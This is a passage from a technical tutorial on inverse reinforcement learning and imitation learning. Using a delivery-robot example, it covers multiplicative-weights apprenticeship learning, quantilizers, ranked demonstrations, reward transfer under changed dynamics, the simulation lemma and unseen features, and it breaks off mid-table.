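The units determine how the learner's gain is split between time and grass. With grass in centimetres, the best mixture is about 75% B and 25% C, which is 0.75 minutes faster than the operator and crosses almost exactly as much grass. With grass in kilometres, it is about 75% B and 25% A, which saves almost no time but halves the grass. Both mixtures beat the operator for every positive g, so a poor choice of units can make the gain lopsided but can't make the learner do worse than the operator.

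### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

A direct solution of the game would have to consider every deterministic policy, and most environments have far too many. Syed and Schapire instead adapt an algorithm by Freund and Schapire that needs only one policy at a time. It starts with equal weights on the k features and repeats three steps for T rounds:

1. Compute the best policy for the current weights.
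2. Compute its feature expectations, and subtract the expert's to get its gain on each feature.
3. Multiply each feature's weight by β raised to the power ((1 − γ) × gain + 2)/4, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

β is slightly below 1, so a feature on which the policy is far ahead of the expert loses weight relative to one on which it is behind. The result is a mixed policy that picks each of the T computed policies with equal probability.

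For the coin-tossing operator, A and B tie at the equal starting weights. Suppose the algorithm picks B. B's gain in avoided grass exceeds its gain in minutes by 0.5, so weight moves from grass to minutes. Once the weight on minutes passes 0.8, C becomes the best route. Its gain in minutes exceeds its gain in avoided grass by 4.5, so weight moves back nine times as far. Nine rounds of B therefore offset one round of C, and the mixture approaches 0.9B + 0.1C.

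If the designer divides both features by 10 to fit them into the permitted range of −1 to 1, the algorithm needs a run of about 9,000 rounds to pick C. Shorter runs return B, which already guarantees a gain of 0.5.

Syed and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy satisfies

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε

if the number of rounds and the number m of recorded trajectories are at least

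T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))²

Here ε′ is a third of what remains of ε after subtracting the errors from imperfect features, shortened recordings and approximate computation. If those errors are zero, the 64-region grid with ε = 10 and δ = 0.05 needs about 17,000 rounds and 14,000 trajectories, compared with about 56,000 rounds and 100,000 trajectories under Abbeel and Ng's formulas. Syed and Schapire believe that their smaller number of trajectories would also suffice for the projection algorithm, in which case only the saving in rounds comes from the new method. That saving grows with the number of features k, because the number of rounds T grows with ln k rather than k ln k.

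### When no gain is certain

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first and the learner responds. The learner can then choose the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's.

This argument assumes that the learner can do everything the expert can. Arbital describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star but the learning program can't. A feature-matching algorithm may then put its weight on stars, and a program that tries to collect them may score very few points, even if it could have scored as highly as the human. In the game between the learner and an opponent who chooses the weights, v* can be negative for such a learner, because the opponent can put all the weight on stars.

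If the opponent goes first and some permitted weights make the expert optimal, the opponent can choose those weights, and no response beats the expert. So the gain v* is positive only if no permitted weights make the expert optimal. The coin toss meets this condition because B saves more time and crosses less grass on average. An operator who always takes A does not meet it, because A is optimal for g ≥ 1. If the true g is 0.3, that operator earns 6 and B would earn 7.4, but a learner that knows only the signs of the weights can't safely switch. A learner that also knows g is at most 0.5 can switch to B and gain at least 1 per delivery.

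Bareinboim and colleagues apply the same game to a version of their motorway example without a hidden tail light. The driver accelerates 90% of the time, and accelerating always leads to a good distance. The learner knows only that a good distance has a positive weight α, so it accelerates every time and earns α, compared with the driver's 0.9α. Because the weight is known to be positive, the learner can be certain that removing the driver's occasional mistakes is an improvement, whatever the weight's size.

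Adding the ice feature, by contrast, makes v* zero even for the coin toss. Every route crosses the same amount of ice, so an opponent that puts all the weight on ice makes all policies equal, including B and the coin toss. The ice weight did no harm to feature matching, but in this game the designer should leave out any feature that no available policy can change.

When the sign of a feature is unknown, Syed and Schapire recommend listing the feature twice, once as it is and once negated. No policy can gain on both copies, so v* becomes zero, and if every feature appears twice the learner just mimics the expert. Suppose only grass appears twice. A policy is then sure to do no worse than the coin toss if it crosses exactly 3 metres of grass on average and saves at least 7.5 minutes. Taking B on 75% of deliveries and C on 25% meets both conditions and saves 8.25 minutes, so the robot can still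 beat the coin toss on time saved, the feature whose sign it knows. But because v* is zero, the theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm finds this improvement.

### Learning from bad drivers

On Syed and Schapire's simulated highway, the collision feature is 0 during contact with another car and ½ otherwise, the off-road feature is 0 on the grass and ½ otherwise, and the speed feature is ½, ¾ or 1 for the three possible speeds. The projection algorithm faithfully copied both of their bad demonstrators. The table shows the results of running the multiplicative weights algorithm with the same demonstrators and with no demonstrator.

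| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Learned from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Demonstrator who tries to crash | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Learned from that demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Learned without a demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The improvement on the fast demonstrator goes beyond what the theorem guarantees. This driver already drives at top speed, so he is optimal under a reward that counts only speed, and v* is zero. The algorithm halved the collisions, probably because the weight on collisions never falls to exactly zero during the search, so each computed policy avoids crashes when it can do so without slowing down.

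The last row comes from setting μ_E to zero, which makes the algorithm look for the policy with the best worst-case reward. Syed and Schapire report that the resulting policy drives as fast as it can without risking a collision or leaving the road. The worst case always concerns safety because they scaled the features so that speed never scores below ½ and the other two never score above it. Similarly, without an operator's demonstrations to show that crossing some grass is acceptable, the robot would always take A, because its worst case is that only grass matters.

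### Staying close to what the demonstrator does

Like feature matching, the game depends on a complete feature list, so it can send the robot past the school on D if the list omits schools. Limiting how far the robot departs from the operator's habits protects against such omissions.

Let ρ_E(s,a) and ρ_π(s,a) be the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. Suppose the learner visits no pair more than C times as often as the expert, so that ρ_π(s,a) ≤ C·ρ_E(s,a) everywhere. Then for any cost c(s,a) that is never negative,

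cost of π = Σ ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ C · Σ ρ_E(s,a) c(s,a) = C × cost of the expert

The bound holds without anyone knowing the cost or expressing it in features. If the expert never incurs the cost, neither does the learner. The bound also covers rewards if the cost is defined as the shortfall from the highest possible reward.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) apply this idea to an agent that optimises an imperfect goal. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so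 the expected cost is at most 1/q times as high, or 10 times for q = 0.1. Quantilizers get the highest expected utility of all strategies with this cost guarantee, because they raise the best actions to the permitted limit first.

Suppose the operator takes F, the shortcut across the park, on one delivery in 1,000, and each use of F causes a hidden loss of 100. The operator then loses 0.1 per delivery on average. A robot that ranks F first and always takes its top-ranked route loses 100 on every delivery. A 0.5-quantilizer with the same ranking takes F on one delivery in 500 and loses 0.2 per delivery on average.

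This limits the damage from a bad ranking but does not guarantee an improvement. When the operator chooses A, B and C on 10%, 40% and 50% of deliveries and the fitted weights rank C first, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes C. If g is 0.6, the operator falls short of the best route by 0.78 per delivery and the robot by 1.4, so the robot does worse than the operator while staying within the permitted factor of 2. The coin-tossing operator never takes B, so the robot can't either, however large the permitted factor is, and the bound rules out the improvement that the game finds.

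MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In repeated games the factors multiply, so a robot that doubles the probability of a risky action at each of ten steps makes the full sequence 1,024 times as likely. To keep the factor at 2, the designer has to limit the visits over the whole run, as in the derivation above, rather than limit each choice separately.

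Syed and Schapire's proposal for unknown dynamics also keeps the learner near the expert. They estimate the dynamics only for state-action pairs that the expert visited often and treat every other pair as leading to a dead state. With enough recordings, this adds only a small error to their guarantee, though the number of recordings needed grows with the cube of the number of states.

### Ranked demonstrations

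A person who can't write down a reward can often say which of two demonstrations was better. In 2019, Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from such rankings and then optimises it. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) describes how T-REX cuts the demonstrations into snippets and fits a reward under which the higher-ranked snippet of each pair tends to score higher. The fit assumes that a judge prefers snippet i to snippet j with probability exp(Rᵢ)/(exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)), where Rᵢ is the total reward of snippet i.

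A ranking of the demonstrations can show that an undemonstrated route is better than all of them, which their frequencies cannot. Suppose a judge sees one delivery by A and one by C and prefers C. Then 9 − 6g > 6, so g is below 0.5. The park route F, which saves 14 minutes and crosses 14 metres of grass, beats all the others for every such g, so one reliable comparison is enough to send the robot along a route nobody demonstrated. But this conclusion assumes that the penalty per metre is the same at 14 metres as at 6, and neither delivery provides evidence about that.

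The robot can also use a ranking more cautiously, by imitating only the better demonstrations. If a judge ranks B above A and A above C, the best half of the 10/40/50 operator's deliveries is all those by B and A. Copying that half means taking B 80% of the time and A 20%. At g = 0.6 this earns 6.64, compared with the operator's 6.02. This policy is also a 0.5-quantilizer, so any hidden harm is at most twice the operator's.

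Shah and colleagues tested T-REX on five simulated control tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task from a deliberately undertrained policy. T-REX scored 199 on a pole-balancing task where the demonstrations averaged 116, but −171 on a lunar landing task where they averaged 113. It improved greatly when given the known cost features, scoring 195 on the landing task and 2,657 on a hopping task where the demonstrations averaged 858. It still failed on a walking task, scoring 90 when the demonstrations averaged 891.

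### Recent ways of beating the expert

Shah and colleagues' own method assumes, like Syed and Schapire's, that costs are non-negative weighted sums of known features. It sets a stricter standard, because it tries to do better than each individual demonstration instead of their average. They argue that a demonstrator's idea of acceptable behaviour may change with skill, fatigue or weather, so a good average can hide results that the demonstrator would have rejected. For each cost feature k, the method penalises a run ξ compared with a demonstration ξ̃ by

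max(0, αₖ(fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)) + 1)

where fₖ is the total cost and αₖ is a positive number that sets the margin. The penalty disappears when the run's cost is at least 1/αₖ lower. If this happens for every feature, the run is better under all non-negative weights. For the coin-tossing operator this standard is out of reach, since B crosses more grass than a delivery by A and saves less time than one by C.

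Their online version beat the demonstrations' average return on all five tasks. It also scored 193 on lunar landing with demonstrations from human players, who averaged 173, while every competing method scored below zero. These results depend heavily on the features, as another version shows. It learned its own cost features from demonstrations divided into acceptable and unacceptable. On the landing task with simulated demonstrations, it beat demonstrations on all the original features more than twice as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did. But its average true return was −269, far below the demonstrations' 113, so the task's true return evidently depends on more than those features.

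Kim and colleagues limit how far each demonstrator can be from optimal, and these limits can take the place of known signs. By one of their theorems, demonstrators close to their declared limits rule out the most rewards. If one operator always takes A, another always takes C, and neither is more than 1 per delivery below the best route, only g = 0.5 remains possible. Another of their bounds is tighter when some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal.

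Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, assume that the true reward favours novelty. Their learner imitates the expert but also earns a curiosity reward where a model trained on the demonstrations predicts the next state badly. It earns a further bonus for states unlike those it has recently visited. On six Atari games, they gave it a tenth of a recording that ended at the player's first death. It outscored the expert on all six, averaging 5.33 times the expert's score, although results varied widely between runs.

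Curiosity accounts for most of this. The factor was still 4.71 without the imitation reward, but it fell to 0.64 without the curiosity reward. Progress in these games tends to bring new scenes, so seeking novelty raises the score. The gains were smaller on simulated robot control, and Zhao and colleagues name the alignment between reward and novelty as a limitation of their method. They also say their theoretical guarantee does not directly apply to the version they tested. A delivery robot with the same curiosity reward would be drawn to whatever is hardest to predict from the operator's recordings, including ice, whether or not ice is dangerous.

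## What happens when actions have different effects from those in the demonstrations?

The results so far compare policies within a single environment. But a road may flood or close, or an engineer may install what the robot learned in a vehicle with worse brakes. Such changes in the dynamics don't affect the reward weights, because the operator dislikes grass as much as before, but they change the feature totals that all the guarantees above depend on.

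### Harmless directions belong to an environment

Write μ_P(π) for the feature expectations of policy π under the dynamics P. A change v of the weights is a harmless direction under P if

v·(μ_P(π) − μ_P(π′)) = 0 for every pair of policies π and π′.

The proof that such a change alters no comparison takes one line. Under the weights w + v, the difference in value between two policies is

(w + v)·(μ_P(π) − μ_P(π′)) = w·(μ_P(π) − μ_P(π′)) + 0,

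which is the difference under w. No other change is harmless for all weights. If v·d = c for some feature difference d and c isn't zero, then for any weights with w·d = −c/2 the two policies swap places when v is added. (Doubling the weights also preserves every ranking, but it adds w itself, so it is a different change for each w.)

For the robot, the differences between routes are (2, 2, 0) from A to B and (1, 4, 0) from B to C. Only changes to the ice weight are at right angles to both. If C had been closed during the demonstrations, only the difference (2, 2, 0) would remain, so the direction (1, −1, 0), which makes minutes more valuable and grass worse by the same amount, would be harmless too. The table compares two sets of weights that differ only in this direction.

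| Weights on minutes and grass | A | B and D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.3) | 6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| (2, −1.3) | 12 | 13.4 | 10.2 |

B and D each beat A by 1.4 under both sets of weights, so even an operator with a known degree of randomness would choose among A, B and D with the same frequencies under either set. If C then opens while B and D close, the robot should take C under the first set and A under the second. Frost on B would also make the ice weight matter.

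Changing the direction of a reward can be harmless too. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which the expert earns 1 for each step in state 1. In the environment where the demonstrations were recorded, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. Every policy therefore spends the same time in state 1 on average, so a reward of −1 for each step in that state explains the expert's behaviour just as well.

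In their new environment, state 0 always leads to state 1, and in state 1 the agent can either stay or return to 0. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, γ is 0.9, and there is no bonus for random behaviour. The best policy stays in state 1 and earns 9.5, while a learner that optimises the reversed reward leaves state 1 whenever it can and earns 5.0.

Potential-based shaping is a standard way to change a reward without changing the optimal policies. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, and these terms cancel along a run except for the starting state's. If every state-action pair has its own weight and every state is reachable, the harmless directions are exactly these changes averaged over next states, so they depend on the transition probabilities.

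An expert who chooses with some randomness reveals everything about the reward weights except the harmless directions. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for linear rewards and an expert who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of known strength. They also show that the unidentifiable directions are the same whatever the expert's weights are, so the demonstration environment alone determines what a learner can infer from an unlimited number of such demonstrations.

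Since several rewards remain, anyone who wants to use one in a new environment has to choose among them. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose explicitly by fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy, for example by requiring the rewards of the actions in each state to sum to zero. This choice doesn't affect behaviour in the original environment, but it can in a new one. In the two-state example, the sum-to-zero rule gives a reward of zero everywhere. A learner that then acts at random earns about 6.6 in the new environment, which is better than the 5.0 from the reversed reward but far below 9.5.

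Even with a suitable rule, errors in estimating the reward in the demonstrator's environment carry over into planning in a different one. Hao and colleagues compare estimating the reward first and planning afterwards with solving both problems together. Solving them together cancels the leading effect of errors in the equation from which they recover the reward, and tests on a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with this analysis. However, the joint method does not correct a wrong normalisation.

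### The policy, the weights or the totals

A learner that moves to a new environment can reuse the policy it learned, reuse the weights it recovered, or try to match the expert's feature totals again. For the robot, the policy is "always D", the weights are given by g = 0.3, and the totals are (8, 2, 0). The table shows the regret of each option after three changes to the environment, for true values of g between 0.25 and 1.

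| Change | Policy "always D" | Weights with g = 0.3 | Totals (8, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D floods and saves only 1 minute | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D close | Not available | Up to 3 | Up to 1.2 |
| A new bridge makes A save 9 minutes | 1.5 to 3 | 0 | 1.5 to 3 |

B and D have equal totals at home, but after the flood D earns 1 − 2g while B still earns 8 − 2g, so the learner that chose D earns 7 less per delivery than it would have with B, whatever the value of g. If B had flooded instead, the learner would have been fine and the operator's usual choice, B, would have failed. Feature matching does not favor either one because it compares totals only under the old dynamics.

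A robot that has learned the weights avoids this problem, since it can plan again with the new totals. It can also use the bridge, which makes A faster than B without any grass, so A is better for every g in the interval. With B and D closed, however, the robot must choose between A and C. C is better if g is below 0.5 and A is better if g is above it, but the demonstrations don't show which is the case. A robot that learned g = 0.3 takes C. If the true value is 0.9, C earns 3.6 and A earns 6, so the robot loses 2.4 per delivery.

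The expert's totals are a more cautious target, but with B and D closed no policy reaches them. A mixture that takes C with probability p has the totals (6 + 3p, 6p), and its squared distance from (8, 2) is

(3p − 2)² + (6p − 2)²

This is smallest at p = 0.4, so the closest mixture is 60% A and 40% C, with totals (7.2, 2.4). It earns 7.2 − 2.4g. Its regret is 0.9 at g = 0.25, where C is best, and 1.2 at g = 1, where A is best. At g = 0.5, A and C tie and the regret is zero.

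The units matter again here because the match is no longer exact. With grass in centimetres, the closest mixture takes C about a third of the time. With grass in kilometres, it takes C about two thirds of the time, and the regret can reach 2. With the bridge, the robot can still match (8, 2, 0) exactly, but an operator who knew about the bridge would no longer produce those totals.

### When the old data say nothing about the new rewards

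The choice between A and C involved a single unknown number within a known interval. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a much more pessimistic result for rewards that can be any function R(s, a, s′) of the state, the action and the next state. They consider data that depend on R only through its average over next states. Changing R without changing this average is called S′-redistribution. They prove that for any two transition distributions τ₁ and τ₂, any reward R₁, and any real-valued function L(s, a), there is a reward R₂ that S′-redistribution under τ₁ produces from R₁ and whose average under τ₂ equals L(s, a) at every state-action pair where τ₁ and τ₂ differ.

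R₁ and R₂ fit the data from the home environment (τ₁) equally well, but the average rewards of R₂ in the new environment (τ₂) can take any values. For each state-action pair, the proof requires rewards for the possible next states whose averages under τ₁ and τ₂ take the required values. This gives two equations, which always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

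For example, suppose route B is equally likely to leave the robot's wheels clean or muddy at home, and the route's average reward there is 7. In a new district, the wheels end up muddy 75% of the time.

| Reward if clean | Reward if muddy | Average at home | Average in the new district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 21 | −7 | 7 | 0 |
| −179 | 193 | 7 | 100 |

The operator's choices at home depend only on the average of 7, so no number of deliveries can distinguish these rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that the same limitation applies to any data that can be computed from the Q-function, which gives the value of taking each action in each state. These data include the behaviour of optimal experts and of both common models of partly random experts.

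The theorem places no limit on how large the rewards are. If the new district had muddy wheels 51% of the time instead of 50%, lowering the average reward from 7 to 0 would take rewards of 357 for clean wheels and −343 for muddy ones. If all rewards must lie between −10 and 10, the average in that district must lie between 6.94 and 7.06. So when rewards are bounded, a small change in the dynamics has a limited effect on the average reward, at least over a single step.

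The theorem also requires that the reward can depend on the next state. If it depends only on the state and the action, it can't distinguish clean from muddy wheels after the same action. Skalse and colleagues note that S′-redistribution then changes nothing, though some ambiguity from potential-based shaping usually remains. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier analyses missed the additional ambiguity because they excluded the next state from the reward.

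But excluding it assumes something about what the expert cares about, and the ambiguity can come back in another form. Suppose "arrived clean" and "arrived muddy" are states with their own rewards. Raising one reward and lowering the other by the same amount is then harmless at home, where the two are equally likely, but not in the new district.

A fixed list of features changes the situation more, because the same few weights must fit every choice. If clean and muddy wheels have identical features, they earn the same reward, and the new average is 7 again. If mud is a listed feature and D never causes any, B and D differ only in mud. If the operator's randomness follows a known model, the learner can then infer the penalty for mud from how much more often the operator takes D than B, and predict B's reward at any probability of mud. Skalse and colleagues expect linear features to reduce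 the ambiguity in this way, but they leave the analysis to future work.

Weights whose only error lies in the home environment's harmless directions also rank the policies of a new environment correctly if every feature difference between those policies is a linear combination of feature differences at home. This is because the error is at right angles to all the home differences, and so to any linear combination of them.

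When this fails, Villin and colleagues bound the learner's loss in any new environment by the sum of two terms. The first is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The second does not shrink as the learner collects more demonstrations in the original environment. It grows with the square of the largest permitted weights and with how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on the directions that the demonstrations did not determine.

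### Small changes

If the new dynamics are close to the old ones, a standard result called the simulation lemma limits how much a policy's value can change. Let T and T′ be the transition probabilities in the demonstrator's environment and the new one, and let rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. Let Δ be the largest value, over all states and actions, of the sum of absolute differences between T and T′ across next states. Δ ranges from 0 to 2.

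The usual proof, which *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) repeats, follows the same policy under both dynamics and adds up the errors that each step introduces:

V_T(π) − V_T′(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · γ Σ_s′ (T(s′|sₜ,aₜ) − T′(s′|sₜ,aₜ)) V_T′(s′) ]

The average is over runs under T, and V_T′(s′) is the value of continuing from s′ under T′. That value is at most R_max/(1 − γ) in size, so each step contributes at most γΔR_max/(1 − γ), discounted by γᵗ. Summing over all steps gives

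|V_T(π) − V_T′(π)| ≤ γΔR_max/(1 − γ)²

Let K be the right-hand side. The new environment's best policy earns at most K more there than in the original environment, and the learner's policy earns at most K less. The learner's regret in the new environment is therefore at most its regret in the original one plus 2K. A policy that matches a near-optimal expert stays near-optimal under small changes in the dynamics, even if the weights are unknown, as long as R_max bounds the reward.

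*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) emphasises that the bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), so it loosens quickly as the horizon gets longer. With R_max = 1 and Δ = 0.01, K is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, where the highest possible value is 10. At γ = 0.99, K is 99 and the highest possible value is 100, so the bound is almost uninformative.

Part of this is slack in the formula. Imagine running the policy in both environments side by side. At each step they can be made to reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − Δ/2, and rewards can only differ after the runs separate. Counting this way gives

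|V_T(π) − V_T′(π)| ≤ γΔR_max / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γΔ/2)),

which is 0.86 at γ = 0.9 and 66 at γ = 0.99. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a tight bound on the error and show that the original lemma is the best linear approximation to it for small changes. So without further assumptions about the environment, long horizons can make small changes very costly. The worst case needs every error to push the run towards lower reward, with no chance to recover, and many tasks are more forgiving than that.

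This protection applies only to a policy that stays the same. If the robot plans again using recovered weights that leave a tie in the demonstration environment, as g = 1 does between A and B, a tiny change can lead it to a worse choice. Suppose it takes B until roadworks slow that route by six seconds, then plans again and switches to A. If the true g is 0.4, a change worth 0.1 leads to a regret of 1.1. The robot would have had no regret if it had kept taking B.

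Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) avoid such jumps by assuming that both the expert and the learner maximise reward plus a bonus that keeps their choices partly random. Optimal behaviour then varies smoothly with the reward and the dynamics. Under this assumption, they give a sufficient condition for a reward recovered from one expert to transfer to small changes in the dynamics.

### When the expert and the learner face different dynamics

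So far the learner knew both environments. Often the expert works with different equipment, and the learner receives only the expert's totals. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a maximum causal entropy learner that has to match, in its own environment, how often the expert visited each state in another one. The paper compares this learner with one that gets demonstrations from its own environment. If both can match what they are given, their true rewards differ by at most the K of the simulation lemma, with Δ now the difference between the expert's and the learner's dynamics. Each learner collects exactly the reward collected by the expert in its demonstrations, so the gap is the difference between what an optimal expert earns in the two environments.

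Their example shows how such a learner goes wrong. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state worth 1 per step, and the other leads to a bad state worth −1 per step. The agent then stays in that state forever. The first action always works in the learner's environment, but in the expert's environment it leads to the bad state with probability ε.

The expert always chooses the good action but still ends up in the bad state with probability ε. To visit the bad state equally often, the learner has to choose the bad action with probability ε. This loses 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 1.8 out of a possible 9 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The learner would have lost nothing by copying the expert's policy.

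Viano and colleagues take this example as evidence that their bound is tight. It shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but it doesn't establish the dependence on the horizon, because the bound for these numbers is 18, ten times the actual loss.

The delivery robot could make the same mistake. Suppose the operator always aims for B, but poor signs send the vehicle down C on 10% of deliveries. The recorded totals are (8.1, 2.4, 0). A robot that reads maps correctly would match them by choosing C on purpose on 10% of deliveries, which lowers its reward by 0.3 per delivery at g = 1.

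The opposite problem arises when the learner is less capable than the expert. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation without access to the expert's actions, notes that a learner with different dynamics may be unable to reproduce the expert's moves from one state to the next. Viano and colleagues give a test for this. The learner's visits must satisfy linear equations that require it to enter each state as often as it leaves. The learner can match the expert only if the expert's visits are consistent with these equations under the learner's dynamics. With B and D closed, the robot fails a test of this kind, so it can only get as close to a match as its dynamics allow.

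Their remedy is to train the learner against an opponent that takes control at each step with some fixed probability and makes the worst move. The learner must reproduce the expert's visits despite this interference. In the two-action example, an opponent that acts with probability ε causes exactly the same failures as the expert's equipment did, so the learner itself can always choose the good action, and the loss disappears.

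The tests used five grid environments in which some moves end in a random cell. The probability of such a move was up to 0.2 for the expert and up to 0.1 for the learner. Ordinary maximum causal entropy learning got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust version stayed close to the best possible performance. The robust version did slightly worse than the ordinary method in some cases where the expert's moves were reliable. The main results use the best-performing opponent strength, which a designer would have to guess from a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics. If the opponent is too weak, performance again declines steadily as the mismatch grows, and if it is too strong, the learner becomes overcautious.

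Other researchers ignore the expert's actions and match only the states it visited, since a different body may need different actions to reach the same states. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (2023) tests such a method with simulated experts whose bodies differ from the learner's, including a four-legged walker with an amputated leg and a running robot with a much shorter torso. The method was generally more robust than three competing methods. But matching visited states still assumes that the learner should go where the expert went, the assumption that failed with the two actions.

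Villin and colleagues directly compared carrying over a policy with carrying over a reward. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions and gave each method 100 expert trajectories. Methods limited to one environment got all 100 from one of the ten environments in the training set. The table shows the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments, for training sets whose environments differed from each other about equally and for sets where some differed more than others.

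| Method | What it carries over | Equal differences | Varied differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Policy | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Reward learning from one environment | Reward | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Generative adversarial imitation | Discriminator's reward | 0.27 | 0.96 |

Copying the policy did better than recovering a reward from the same environment and optimising it in the new ones. Errors in the recovered reward along directions that had no effect in the original environment can change the plan in a new one, whereas a copied policy does not change. When all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well on those environments. Spreading the 100 trajectories over several environments lowered the loss of reward learning to about 0.03 and 0.14.

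## What happens in situations that contain something the demonstrations never showed?

A change in the dynamics changes the totals of familiar features, but a new district can also contain a surface the operator never drove on. Whether the robot should use that surface depends on the surface's reward weight, and the recordings may contain no information about that weight. How much they contain depends on whether the operator could have used the surface and chose not to.

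### Absent features and avoided features

In the old district no route crosses ice, so the ice weight i can be any number. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that rewards on transitions that can't occur can take any value without affecting behaviour in the home environment.

Now suppose the old district did have an icy route, E, with totals (10, 2, 5). (This reuses the letter of an earlier route with totals (7.5, 3, 0).) The operator knew about E and still always took B. If the operator is optimal, then

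8 − 2g ≥ 10 − 2g + 5i, which gives i ≤ −0.4.

The grass terms cancel because both routes cross 2 metres of grass. The demonstrations therefore put no limit on the weight of an absent feature, but they limit the weight of an avoided feature on one side.

An upper limit on i may not be enough to rank a new route. Suppose a new route H has totals (9, 2, 0.5), so it saves one more minute than B but crosses half a metre of ice. H beats B when 1 + 0.5i is positive, which means i is above −2. Both i = −1 and i = −5 are consistent with the operator avoiding E, but H is 0.5 better than B in the first case and 1.5 worse in the second. The recordings give a lower limit on i only if the operator accepts some ice. If H had also been open during the recordings and the operator had taken it, i would lie between −2, where H ties with B, and about −0.22, where H ties with E.

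The projection algorithm shows the same difference. Starting from A in the old district, the last weights it searched with before finding B were (0.8, −0.4, 0), with the zero on ice. If E is open, it is the best route under these weights, so the algorithm adds E to the mixture. The mixture now crosses more ice than the operator does, and the next weights are about (0.60, −0.37, −0.36). These penalize ice by 0.61 minutes per metre, which is enough to make B the best route again. But a robot that kept these weights would take H, although the operator's choices are equally consistent with an ice penalty of 5.

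### What a default costs

A planner needs a number for every weight, so a feature missing from the demonstrations gets a default weight, often zero. If the demonstrations never showed ice, a maximum-entropy fit that starts at zero leaves the ice weight there, and a penalty on large weights pulls it to zero from any other starting value.

Suppose g = 0.5, the old district had no icy routes, and E opens in the new district. With i = 0, the planner calculates a value of 9 for E and 7 for B, so it takes E. If i is really −2, E earns 10 − 1 − 10 = −1, and the robot loses 8 per delivery compared with taking B. Each extra unit of penalty per metre of ice adds 5 to the loss, and nothing in the recordings limits how large the penalty could be.

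A pessimistic default can also lose reward. A planner with i = −2 stays on B, which loses 2 per delivery if ice is harmless and more if ice is good for the robot, say because it cools an overheating motor. No default is right for every new surface, and the recordings don't show whether the default for a particular surface is too high or too low.

### Matching the old totals as a form of caution

A learner that keeps trying to match the operator's totals doesn't need a default. Its target is (8, 2, 0), and E misses that by 2 minutes and 5 metres of ice, so the learner stays on B or D. It would avoid a harmless surface for the same reason, but it can't do worse than the operator as long as B or D is open and unchanged.

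The outcome depends on whether ice is in the feature list. Suppose 5 metres of D freeze over. With an ice column, D's totals become (8, 2, 5), and the learner takes B. Without one, D's totals stay (8, 2), and the learner may well choose D. At i = −2, the ice then lowers the reward by 10 per delivery, while the learner's own check still shows a perfect match.

The caution also fails when no policy reaches the target. If B, C and D close and only A and H remain, the learner takes the mixture closest to (8, 2, 0), which is about 75% H and 25% A. It then crosses ice on most deliveries, although the target contains none. H's half metre of ice adds little to the distance because the distance gives a metre of ice the same weight as a metre of grass or a minute. If i is −20, H earns −2 and A earns 6, so the learner earns about 6 less per delivery than it would by always taking A.

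### Features that appear together

A new setting can also separate two things that always occurred together. Suppose every metre of grass in the old district lies in a public park. The operator may dislike grass, because it is slow to clean off the wheels, or may dislike disturbing people in the park. Let g₁ be the penalty per metre of grass and g₂ the penalty per metre of park. At home both features have the same total m under every policy, so

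−g₁m − g₂m = −(g₁ + g₂)m

and only the sum matters. Raising g₁ and lowering g₂ by the same amount is a harmless direction. The operator's choice of B puts the sum between 0.25 and 1, but it puts no limit on either penalty alone.

In the new district, a paved path runs through a park and a grass verge runs beside a road. The table gives their rewards when the sum is 0.5 and the operator dislikes only one of the two things.

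| Option | Minutes saved | Grass | Park | Reward if only grass is bad | Reward if only parks are bad |
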